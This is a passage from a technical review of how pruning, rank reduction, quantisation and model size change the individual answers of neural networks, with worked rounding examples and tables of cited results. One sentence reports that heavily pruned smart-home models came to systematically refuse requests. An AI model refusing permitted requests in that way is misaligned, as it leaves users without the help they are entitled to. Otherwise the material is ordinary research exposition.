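The results for 30% pruning are therefore indistinguishable from noise. At 50%, the class result is distinguishable from noise, but the image count is barely above the noise level. At 70% and 90%, both results are well above that level, although roughly 2,000 of the 5,136 images at 90% would probably have changed anyway.

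The finding that affected images are hard also holds, but less strongly. The full network got 26% of the images affected by 30% pruning right, though nearly all the changes at that level may be noise. It got 39.8% of the images affected by 90% pruning right, so heavier pruning also affects easier images.

Hooker and colleagues concluded that quantisation does less harm than pruning, but their results support this only in part. They compared 8-bit fixed-point weights with 90% pruning, which reduced accuracy far more. Pruning 30% of the weights gave the same accuracy as 8-bit quantisation and affected fewer classes (68 against 119).

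The results for the other two datasets are mixed. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the test marked one class at 30% and 50% pruning, none at 70% and two at 90%. This is weak evidence, because the test would mark one class in every two comparisons by chance alone. On CelebA, where the task was to tell whether a celebrity is blond, 90% pruning affected 3,229 images, and using 8-bit weights affected about 400. The full network classified half of the 3,229 correctly, which is no better than guessing.

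### When removing part of a network corrects its answers

Lowering the rank of a weight matrix can also raise a model's score. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) replaced one weight matrix in a trained language model with the closest matrix of a chosen lower rank, which they got by keeping only the original's strongest modes. They called this layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER. They tried many layers and ranks on a fifth of the questions, then tested the best combination on the rest, without retraining the model.

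On CounterFact, a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia, LASER raised the accuracy of the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J from 13.1% to 24.0%. The gain for Llama 2 was much smaller, from 35.6% to 37.6%, and on a harder question set GPT-J did not improve at all. Reducing the rank helped most in late feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, and hurt performance in early ones.

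When a mild reduction corrected GPT-J's answer to a question, the answer stayed correct after a stronger reduction. Accuracy improved most on facts that appear rarely in the training data. Before the reduction, GPT-J had often answered the corrected questions with common words such as "the" or "of".

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, explain why. They gave Pythia-1B the words "Madrid is located in". The full model assigned a probability of 0.499 to "the" and 0.079 to "Spain". After LASER, the probability of "the" fell to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.300. The removed part seems to have stored which word usually follows "in".

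Chen and colleagues reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer. In its training text, a trigger symbol preceded the right symbol half of the time and a meaningless filler the other half. The full network predicted the filler with a probability of about one half, which matched the training text. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, the network gave the right symbol a probability of about 0.98. That layer had stored the filler, while the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, had learned to find the right symbol.

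But "the" can begin a true continuation, since Madrid is located in the centre of Spain. CounterFact counts it as wrong because the test requires a one-word answer. Some of LASER's gain may therefore come from answering in the required format rather than from recovering knowledge.

In a follow-up, *Compress to Impress*, Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the method can raise accuracy, by up to 24.6 percentage points in their version. They needed only 100 examples to choose which matrices to reduce, and they say this is because the adjustment mostly concerns the style of the prompts.

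Weak modes are not always noise. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reports that in some feed-forward matrices, removing the weakest tenth of the modes did more harm than removing a tenth from the middle. LASER's results are consistent with this, because LASER lowers the rank only of matrices where a search found that doing so helps.

### Facts, context and reasoning

Most pruning of language models removes weights throughout the network. The two usual methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, prune a model after it has been trained. They run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to judge which weights matter. SparseGPT then adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output close to what it was, while Wanda leaves them unchanged.

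In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) used SparseGPT to test which abilities pruning damages first. They pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and recorded how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

| Task | Weights removable |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact with no help | 30–40% |
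| Answering from a passage in the prompt | 50–60% |
| Answering from a passage that contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Learning a rule for sorting numbers from 32 examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

Jin and colleagues suggest that storing more facts takes more parameters, whereas a small set of weights may be enough for learning from examples. This fits the theory that a network short of memory should lose arbitrary facts before rules. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that question answering broke down abruptly, while the larger models' scores on reasoning benchmarks barely changed up to 50–60% pruning.

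Yet von Rad and colleagues found in 2026 that pruning lowered scores on reasoning tests more than on knowledge tests. After Wanda removed half of its weights, Llama 3.1 8B kept 84% of its original score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76.8% to 19.5%.

The two studies used similar names for different measurements. Jin and colleagues asked models to produce facts, while von Rad and colleagues tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The context tasks of Jin and colleagues needed only a short answer, whereas a mathematics problem needs a long chain of steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a ten-step chain about 90% of the time, but one that gets 95% right completes it only about 60% of the time.

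Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested the effect of answer format directly. They gave Qwen3-8B questions in nine languages, each with a passage that contained the answer, before and after using Wanda to prune half of its weights. For 39% of the Swahili questions that the full model got right both in its own words and as multiple choice, the pruned model still picked the answer from four options but could no longer produce it. The share was 12% in English and 50% in Bengali.

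Lucky guessing does not explain this. If pruning had erased the answers, the model would have picked the wrong option about three times out of four, but it failed few questions in both formats. The first token of the right answer typically still ranked third or fourth among about 152,000 candidates. Pruning lowered the share of questions for which the model's single most likely answer was right from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share for which at least one of ten random samples was right fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

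Some of the new answers are vaguer rather than false. Asked when explorers discovered the Azores, the full model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues count the second answer as wrong, although 1427 is in the 15th century.

Studies of other tasks found a similar loss of detail. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang and Lange (2026) pruned and then retrained four language models that turn requests into commands for household devices. The models lost the specifics of a command before they lost its general intent. Heavy pruning also made some models systematically refuse requests.

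The length of the chain explains only part of the damage to reasoning. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), removing whole layers cut accuracy on simple arithmetic from 72.5% to 29% on average, and retraining did not fully restore it. Removing layers reduces depth, the capacity that matters most for sequential steps.

*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes pruned reasoning models that reach the right answer, then repeat themselves and never give it as their final answer. The study counts these responses as wrong, so a reasoning score can fall sharply even when the model found the solution.

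Jin and colleagues' finding thus still holds, at least in English, when producing facts is compared with finding short answers in a passage, but it does not extend to long reasoning.

### Pruned models that invent less

Pruning can reduce hallucination in summaries. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared summaries from five language models before and after SparseGPT or Wanda removed half of each model's weights. The risk of hallucination, measured automatically by how well a summary matches its source, was significantly lower after pruning in 284 of 300 comparisons.

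Human readers then compared 100 pairs of summaries for each of two models and noted which one in each pair was worse.

| Which summary had more of the problem | Llama 2 7B, full | Llama 2 7B, pruned | Mistral 7B, full | Mistral 7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Missing information | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Repetition | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The improvement for Llama 2 is substantial, but the difference for Mistral could easily be chance. The pruned models also shared more wording with the source text, and their measured risk was lower when they shared more. Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes stored knowledge and makes a model rely more on the document. Copying from the document helps a model avoid inventing things, but it can leave out important content.

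Later work limits this result to tasks that supply a source. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the effect of pruning standard models depends on the task. Von Rad and colleagues tested for misinformation, hallucination and flattery, and found that pruned versions of Llama 3.1 8B kept between 56% and 92% of the original truthfulness score. The lowest score came from using Wanda to remove two weights from every block of four. In the summarisation study, this pattern usually lowered hallucination risk more than removing half of the weights without this restriction.

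Pruning can also make false statements harder to catch. Some detectors look for signs of a false statement in a model's internal activity, and pruning disturbs those signs. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) presents a method for pruning more carefully in the layers where the signs are strongest, which improved the detection of hallucinations.

### Frequency, difficulty or method

The evidence is inconsistent on whether pruning a network or lowering its rank does the most damage to rare facts, classes and languages. Hooker and colleagues report that features rare in the data are over-represented among affected images, but LASER helped most with rare facts.

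Whether pruning appears to harm other languages more than English depends on the test. When Wen and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B by 50% and had it write its answers, its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Von Rad and colleagues also report greater harm outside English, but their multilingual score includes an English test of social bias. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B pruned with Wanda kept 66% of its English score and 73% of its average score across 14 languages. They found no consistent extra loss for languages with little training data.

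Effects on social groups are even harder to predict. Von Rad and colleagues measured fairness by whether models recognise stereotypes, disparage groups or favour some groups over others. Pruning to 50% sparsity with Wanda left Llama 3.1 8B with 85% of its fairness score and Qwen2.5 7B with 58%, although Qwen had kept more of its ability on other tasks. Across 17 combinations of model and method, how much performance a model kept did not significantly predict how much fairness it kept.

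Difficulty explains more than rarity does, especially if a difficult example is one with a small margin, where slight damage to the network can change the answer. This would account for the hard images in Hooker and colleagues' study and for the answers that slipped from first place to third or fourth. It also fits the result that heavier pruning affects easier images. But rare things are often difficult too, and none of these studies varied rarity and difficulty separately.

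The pruning method also matters because it determines which weights are removed. Von Rad and colleagues used SparseGPT to make two pruned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with half of the weights removed. The version calibrated on ordinary web text solved 36.9% of the school mathematics problems. The version calibrated on mathematics and science questions solved 55%, and its knowledge scores held up. Both versions had the same number of weights, so the choice of calibration text accounted for about 45% of the 40-percentage-point loss seen with web text.

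### From a damaged network to a small one

Pruning without retraining shows which inputs depend on the removed weights, but not whether a network needs that many weights to do the same task. Charton's network with 300,000 parameters found greatest common divisors about as well as one with 714 million. Pruning the large network to 300,000 weights would keep 0.04% of them and almost certainly make it useless.

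Spare capacity also affects how much damage pruning does. Von Rad and colleagues found that pruned reasoning models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters kept only 6% to 25% of their score on school mathematics, while larger models held up better. Wen and colleagues found that in the Qwen3 family, mainly the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters could still pick the right answer from multiple-choice options after pruning. Smaller ones often lost the ability to recognise the answer as well as to produce it. These results show how much a trained model can lose when pruned, but a model trained at the reduced size from the start might have used its weights quite differently.

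Jin and colleagues made the most useful comparison between pruned networks and networks trained at a smaller size. They used the OPT models, which were all trained on the same amount of text. Going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion reduced accuracy on recalled facts by more than 5%. On questions with a supporting passage, a model with 6.7 billion parameters lost no more than 5%. The same broad ability, fact recall, thus declined first in both pruned and separately trained models. But Jin and colleagues compared accuracy rather than individual answers, so it remains unknown whether a pruned model and a small one miss the same facts or give the same wrong answers.

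## Experiments that store trained models with fewer bits

Quantisation reduces the numerical precision of every weight, so it does a little damage throughout the network, whereas pruning can leave many weights unchanged.

### Rounding four weights

The simplest method of quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest value on an evenly spaced scale. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, give the step between neighbouring values for b bits as

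(largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1).

Suppose that a group of four weights runs from −0.60 to 0.90. With four bits, the step is 1.5 / 15 = 0.1.

| Weight | Stored as | Error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | −0.6 | 0 |
| −0.24 | −0.2 | +0.04 |
| 0.14 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 |

Suppose also that these weights compute answer A's score minus answer B's score, so the network outputs A if the result is positive.

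| Inputs | Result before rounding | Result after rounding | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −2, 1, 0 | 0.02 | −0.10 | Changes from A to B |
| −1, 2, −1, 0 | −0.02 | 0.10 | Changes from B to A |
| 0, −2, 1, 1 | 1.52 | 1.40 | Stays A |

Rounding moves all three results by 0.12. The first two answers change because their margins were only 0.02, while the third stays the same because its margin was more than 0.12. If A is the right answer in all three cases, rounding causes one new error and corrects an old one.

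A real layer adds up thousands of such products, and most of the errors cancel. With 1,000 weights, a rounding step of 0.1 and inputs of 1 or −1, the errors could total as much as 50, but they typically total about 0.9. The next layer receives these slightly wrong inputs and adds its own rounding errors.

One unusually large weight widens the gap between the values that can be stored for every weight sharing its scale, so most methods give each small group of weights its own scale. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compared group sizes on Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that picks one of several named options. At four bits, one scale per weight table changed 76% of its answers on 1,494 synthetic questions, one scale per row changed 9.6%, and one scale per 32 weights changed 5.5%. The number of bits alone therefore describes a model's precision poorly.

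### Margins and coin tosses

We can turn the example into a general account of flips by treating the total rounding error as random. Suppose that it is as likely to raise a margin as to lower it, and that it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An answer with margin m then changes with probability

Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This gives 50% for an exact tie, 16% for a margin of σ, 2.3% for 2σ and about 0.1% for 3σ.

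On this account, a history question and an algebra question with equal margins are equally at risk. Someone who sees only the questions would find the flips scattered across topics. Running the original model would identify the near ties, which are the answers at risk, but not which of them will flip.

The wrong answers may still follow a rule if the runners-up, the answers with the second-highest scores, follow one. In the modular-addition network with a single wave of frequency 5, the runner-up was always 45 away from the right answer, so errors caused by coarse scores would be predictable. For most questions put to a language model, the runner-up follows no such rule.

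### Level accuracy, changed answers

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced flips, answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse, as a measure for compressed language models. It compared 16-bit versions of the Llama 2 and Yi models with quantised copies on seven tests. The copies' accuracy mostly stayed within two percentage points of the 16-bit versions', but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

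Rounding can correct almost as many answers as it spoils. In the reported results for Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a test with four options per question, the original model got 63.2% of the questions right. Four-bit storage changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones, or 3.2% and 4.9% of all questions. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, so the model gained 2.4 percentage points and lost 3.2, a net loss of 0.8.

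The wrong answers changed more often because their margins were smaller. The gap in probability between the model's top two options averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A random switch from a wrong answer to one of the other three options would be right only a third of the time, so the right option must often have been a close second.

The most striking case is a model from the company Cohere, tested on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. It solved 917 problems (69.522%) at both 16 and 8 bits, yet 12.4% of its answers changed between right and wrong. At 8 bits, it failed 82 problems it had solved at 16 bits and solved 82 it had failed. At 4 bits, it lost 336 and gained 82. Rounding therefore does not always produce equal gains and losses, and heavy rounding can clearly reduce accuracy.

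The term "8-bit" also covers different methods. On MMLU, 0.26% of Llama 2 70B's answers flipped when only the weights were rounded to 8 bits, but 3.3% flipped with a common method that also rounds the numbers passing between layers.

### Flips without any rounding

Some answers change even if nobody alters the weights. Computers round every sum, so the result depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order can depend on the software, the chip and which other requests the computer processes in the same batch. A transformer is deterministic in principle, but in practice, when two answers are nearly tied, it can give a different one from one run to the next.

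In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured these effects on Clef-flash and Clef, models with 9 and 27 billion parameters that choose from fixed lists of options. They asked each model the same 2,400 questions and counted every changed answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another.

| What changed | Clef-flash (9 billion) | Clef (27 billion) |
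|---|---|---|
| Restart with identical settings | 0–20 | 0–22 |
| Different software, 16 bits | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Different batch size | 8 | 15 |
| Different routine for one kind of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit storage, two formats | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| 4-bit storage, two formats | 139 | 84–136 |

The effect of 4-bit storage is clearly larger than the noise, but the effect of 8-bit storage is harder to distinguish from it. The milder 8-bit format changed 25 of Clef's answers, while switching software alone changed 16, and the difference could be due to chance.

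On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of Clef got only six fewer right than the original, because 436 answers changed from right to wrong and 430 changed from wrong to right.

The noise can be higher when a model writes out its work, because one changed word can change the rest of the solution. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a model with four billion parameters on 3,380 questions. Sending the same questions in a different order flipped 1.7% of the answers, and storing the weights with eight bits flipped 3.4%.

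Rane repeated the test with routines that fix the order of addition. The noise fell to zero, and 8-bit weights still flipped 3.4%, twice the 1.7% that subtracting one figure from the other would attribute to rounding. Subtraction gives too low a figure because independent disturbances to the same margins don't simply add up. If the noise is half as large as the rounding error, the two together have a standard deviation only 12% larger than rounding alone (√(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12).

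Serving features that should not affect the answers flipped the outcome on 4.5% to 6.5% of Rane's hardest mathematics problems. The 12.4% in the Cohere example is well above that, so most of it probably comes from 8-bit storage, though Dutta and colleagues used a different model, software and set of problems.

### Testing the margin account

The most direct test used reward models, which score answers so that a program can choose the better of two. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) estimated σ from the change in each model's margins after 4-bit storage. Between 89% and 100% of flips occurred at margins below 2σ. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30 combinations of model and method, typically by 20% to 45%, so it is better at ranking answers by risk than at counting flips.

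They also found that small models are more fragile because they have more noise relative to their margins. In one family, the share of decisions with margins below 2σ fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion, and the share that flipped under the same 4-bit method fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

Even symmetrical noise can lower a good model's accuracy, because more of its answers are right than wrong, so more can become wrong than can become right. Before rounding, the smallest model made about 2,613 right decisions and 372 wrong ones. In the worst case, rounding made 265 of the right decisions (10%) wrong and 101 of the wrong ones (27%) right.

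The formula failed for some general language models that judge answers by writing "A" or "B". For one model with three billion parameters, the formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Some of these flips happened at margins of 3σ to 5σ, where almost none would occur if the errors followed a bell curve.

Results from other kinds of model fit the basic idea. Kiseleva (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, stored image classifiers with six bits. This lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but it changed 5.3% of all answers and 24.5% of those with low margins. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports that 47% of near ties flipped in one language model and 51% in another, close to the half that the coin-toss account predicts.

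Small margins are common on unfamiliar questions. Khan and Tiwari's model had a margin below 1, measured as a difference in log-probability, on 4% of questions like those in its training data and on 59% of questions from public tests. Four-bit storage changed 4.3% of its answers to the familiar questions and 21.4% of its answers to the public test questions. As a rough rule, an observer without access to the margins could expect more changes on questions unlike the training data.

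### Is there a direction beneath the flips?

Flips that look scattered could still partly reflect a steady push towards certain answers. One possibility is that quantisation pushes competing answers towards a tie. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama found in 2026 that quantisation shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. Khan and Tiwari instead found a constant shift. At four bits, the original answer's lead fell by about 0.43 on average, with a random scatter of 1.30.

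Proportional shrinkage can't flip an answer, because a margin cut by a tenth is still positive. Only the random part can push it below zero. A constant drop of 0.43 would flip every answer with a margin below 0.43. Both changes push the model away from its original answer, whatever the topic.

Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Flip*, looked for a shift in a more specific direction in LLaVA, a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They asked it 9,000 yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs. To get an output for comparison, they replaced the model's internal representation of each photograph with a fixed average. They then measured how far 4-bit storage moved the scores towards that output.

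Suppose the score for "yes" is 3 above the score for "no" with the real photograph and 2 below it with the average image, a difference of 5. If quantisation reduces the lead with the real photograph from 3 to 2.6, the scores have moved 0.4 out of 5, or 8% of the way towards the average-image result. Among the questions where replacing the photograph made a measurable difference, the mean shift was 7.6% at four bits and 0.9% at eight bits.

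Only 265 of the 9,000 answers changed at four bits, and the shift did not explain these changes. The new answer matched the output for the average image in 42.6% of these cases, compared with 42.7% when the researchers shuffled the pairs. Since the model almost always answered "no" for the average image, most of the changes must have been from "no" to "yes".

The shift may not be specific to the average image. The scores also moved towards the output for a blank representation, for which the model always answered "yes". Both results could occur if the gap between "yes" and "no" narrowed in general. The shift disappeared or slightly reversed when the replacement was a plain grey picture.

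There is better evidence that quantisation strengthens a model's existing faults. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) studied language models that call software tools. The quantised models' failures had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the originals, and only 0.18% were new. One original model already invented plausible tools, and quantisation made this worse. The margin account explains this, since a flip replaces the model's top choice with the runner-up, which is usually an error the model already made sometimes.

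Which inputs have the largest errors is also partly predictable. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on a collection of web texts. The two methods' errors were strongly correlated across texts (0.82 on average). If each method's errors were randomly distributed across texts, the correlation would be near zero. However, the study compared the size of the errors, and a large error changes an answer only if the margin is small enough.

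Averages can hide opposite shifts in different groups. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports changes in bias that centre on zero overall. But on questions about Nigerians, one model's answers changed from unbiased to biased more often than the reverse, by 11 percentage points. On questions about pansexual people, another model's answers changed from biased to unbiased more often, by 10 points. These results come from 40 and 32 questions respectively, and a few lopsided results could arise by chance when many groups and models are compared.

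### Where long solutions go wrong

As with pruning, small risks add up over a long solution because any of its many decisions can change. This fits the results of Dutta and colleagues, who found that 12% to 32% of answers flipped on GSM8K but only 2% to 5% on short trivia questions.

To find out what goes wrong, Li and colleagues quantised Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters and examined their solutions to mathematics problems. The smallest models lost the most accuracy. On a set of competition problems, 4-bit storage reduced accuracy from 24.0% to 7.2% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 72.5% to 69.6% for one with seven billion.

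They sorted the errors into misunderstandings of the problem, wrong methods, calculation mistakes and breaks in the reasoning. Five language models identified the first error in each solution, and people settled the disagreements. Misunderstandings made up 59.6% of the original models' errors. Wrong methods and calculation mistakes made up a larger share of the quantised models' new errors.

Logical errors seemed to become rarer after quantisation, but Li and colleagues attribute this to earlier errors hiding the logical ones. Each solution is labelled only by its first error, so one with a wrong sum in step two and a gap in its logic in step six counts as a calculation slip.

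The two sets of errors also cover different problems, because the quantised models' errors come only from problems that the original models had solved. A model is less likely to misunderstand a problem that it could solve before quantisation, so the share of misunderstandings should fall even if quantisation causes every type of error equally. A fairer test would rerun the original model with random sampling on the problems it had solved, and sort its new errors in the same way.

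*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of failure in models that reason at length before answering. In some solutions, the model reached the right answer, then expressed doubt about it and ended with a wrong one. The researchers counted such cases for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems.

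| Version | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Errors | Right answer abandoned | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 85.6% | 5,200 | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 71.6% | 6,800 | 142 | 39 | 27% |
| FlatQuant, 4 bits | 66.4% | 8,000 | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 47.0% | 23,400 | 265 | 139 | 52% |

GPTQ and AWQ round a model's weights, and FlatQuant also rounds the numbers that pass between layers. At three bits, AWQ increased the number of abandoned answers from 19 to 139, making them the most common type of error. GPTQ doubled the number of errors at three bits but hardly changed the share that were abandoned answers. Three-bit storage therefore doesn't always raise that share, and the rise to 52% with AWQ is a result for one small model.

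The margin account helps to explain the abandoned answers. Lotfi and colleagues compared the original model and its AWQ version word by word on the same text. The two versions' probabilities differed most where the original's predictions were most uncertain (a correlation of 0.92). Words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively" often appear at those points, and each can start a new line of reasoning. The probabilities changed least for mathematical symbols.

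The researchers then lowered the scores of 50 such words. This reduced abandoned answers by up to 58% and raised accuracy in the AWQ version. Lowering the scores of random words did not help. The model could evidently still solve many of the problems it had been getting wrong.

This seems to conflict with the finding that quantisation mainly causes wrong methods and calculation slips, but the two studies label errors differently. If a model found the right answer, doubted it and then made a slip while checking, Li and colleagues would label the slip, while Lotfi and colleagues would count an abandoned answer. Also, all five models in the study by Lotfi and colleagues were specialised for reasoning, while Li and colleagues mainly tested general-purpose models.

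### Training at low precision

All of these experiments rounded the weights after training. The alternative is quantisation-aware training, in which the network computes with rounded weights during training while the algorithm adjusts more precise copies of them. Training can then find values that still work together after rounding.

*Understanding the Difficulty of Low-Precision Post-Training Quantization for LLMs* compared rounding after training to fine-tuning with rounding, using the same amount of data for both. Rounding after training nearly always did worse, especially at very low precision. Methods that round after training are designed to keep each layer's output close to the original, whereas fine-tuning reduces the error of the whole network, and these aims can conflict.

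Li and colleagues found that brief training after rounding can recover much of the accuracy that 4-bit models lose in mathematics. They tuned the models on as few as 332 examples of corrected solutions, which took three to five minutes. Errors that are so easy to reduce don't prove that four bits are too few for the task. But the tuning added small matrices to the model, so the model also gained some parameters.

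Most small models that people run on their own computers seem to have been rounded after training. Blagojevich and Sunderland made their 4-bit and 8-bit files this way, in the two formats that they say most local users run. Khan and Tiwari found at least nine 8-bit versions of Laya that other people had published, with no evaluation of which answers had changed. The methods that developers of small models use themselves are less clear, because the file format does not reveal them. A developer can train a model for four bits and publish it in an ordinary 4-bit format.

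The evidence on flips may therefore not apply to models trained at low precision, whose weights could adapt during training. Comparing such a model with its 16-bit original would not isolate the effect of low precision, because further training also changes answers. A fair comparison would require training a second copy at 16 bits on the same data for just as long.

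## Comparisons of models of different sizes

Developers often release a language model in several sizes. They usually train each size separately, so the smaller models are small from the start. Comparing sizes therefore comes closer to showing how such networks err than pruning or rounding a large model does. Studies usually measure how much of each model's error repeats from one run to the next.

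### Bias and variance on a single question

Statisticians split average error into bias, which comes from giving the same wrong answer each time, and variance, which comes from giving different answers each time. Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and A is right. A model chooses B nine times and A once. If we write A as (1, 0, 0, 0) and B as (0, 1, 0, 0), the model's average answer is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0).

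- The bias (strictly, the squared bias) is the squared distance between the average answer and the right one, which is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62.
- The variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their average. This distance is 0.02 for each B and 1.62 for the single A, so the variance is (9 × 0.02 + 1.62) / 10 = 0.18.

Squared bias and variance add up to 1.80, the average squared distance between the model's answers and the right one. Variance makes up 0.18 of this, or 10% of the error. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) calls this share error-incoherence. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and it approaches 1 as the average answer approaches the right one.

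| Ten answers (A is right) | Bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 A, 1 B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |
| 1 A, 9 B | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 10% |
| 1 A, 4 B, 3 C, 2 D | 1.10 | 0.70 | 1.80 | 39% |

The top row looks odd, because the most reliable model has the highest error-incoherence. This oddity matters for the results below.

In the classical split of error into bias and variance, variance measures how much a network's answer changes between training runs. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each language model fixed and ran it repeatedly. Their split therefore shows whether the same model repeats an error, but not whether its errors fall on a class of inputs that can be described. The list machine, for example, has no variance by their measure, although its errors follow no pattern.

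### Easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question from each model. Their main comparison of model sizes used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 MMLU questions. For each question, they used ten prompts, each with a different set of worked examples, and drew three answers from each prompt. The variance therefore includes the effects of both changing the examples and random sampling.

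Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions into equal groups by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning, so they treated length as a sign of difficulty. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as the models grew, meaning the larger models' remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions.

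Tests on a set of graduate-level science questions gave a similar result. Other model families followed this pattern less closely. According to *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, error-incoherence in the Gemma 3 family fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. In the Llama 3 family, it did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

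Taken at face value, the Qwen3 results mean that a small model's errors on easy questions are often slips, which another run might correct. On hard questions, a small model may be more likely than a large one to repeat the same wrong answer.

Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. Hägele and colleagues also tested three of the leading commercial models of mid-2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) on science questions, safety questions and software repairs. For the repairs, they recorded which automated tests each version of the code passed. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error due to variance. Even on a single question, the longer half of a model's answers varied more than the shorter half, with about the same accuracy.

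*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation for the result within single questions. A long chain of reasoning can probably make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one. If so, the pattern is a property of the questions and would appear with any model.

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, as theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same.

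### Networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they could control the data. They chose a bowl-shaped function of four variables, much steeper in some directions than in others. They then recorded 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each from an optimiser, an algorithm that moves step by step towards a function's lowest point. Finally, they trained transformers with between 47,000 and five million parameters to read a position as a string of digits and write the optimiser's next step.

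In the test, each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting positions, with each step beginning where the network's previous one had ended. The researchers always used the network's most likely output, so repeating a run would give the same path. Variance here means the scatter of the end points across starting positions, and bias is the distance between the average end point and the true minimum.

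Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster with size. The smallest networks' errors were therefore more systematic. After a certain number of steps, the small networks could no longer follow the right path and stalled, which kept their variance down.

If most paths end to one side of the minimum, an observer can predict the direction of the miss for a new starting position and correct for it. This is closer to the definition of a systematic error than a wrong answer that merely repeats. The LessWrong critique objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, so it is not evidence about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. But to answer the narrower question of how small networks fail, the experiment needs networks that lack ability. The networks grew in depth and width together, so the result does not show which of the two mattered.

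### Why a better model can score as less consistent

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the language-model results and found a problem with the measure. For the main results, Hägele and colleagues had used logarithms of probabilities instead of squared distances, and a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average. When a model answers with a single letter, that letter is assigned a probability of almost 1, and each other letter gets a trillionth rather than zero, because zero has no finite logarithm.

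Take the model that answered A nine times and B once. To get the geometric mean for A, we multiply its ten probabilities and take the tenth root:

(1⁹ × 10⁻¹²)^(1/10) ≈ 0.063.

For B, the same calculation gives about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹. When we rescale the results to add up to 1, A gets all but about one part in four billion. The "average" answer is therefore A, the bias is practically zero, and the single B counts entirely as variance. The model's error-incoherence is 100%, and would still be 100% if the model erred only once in a thousand runs.

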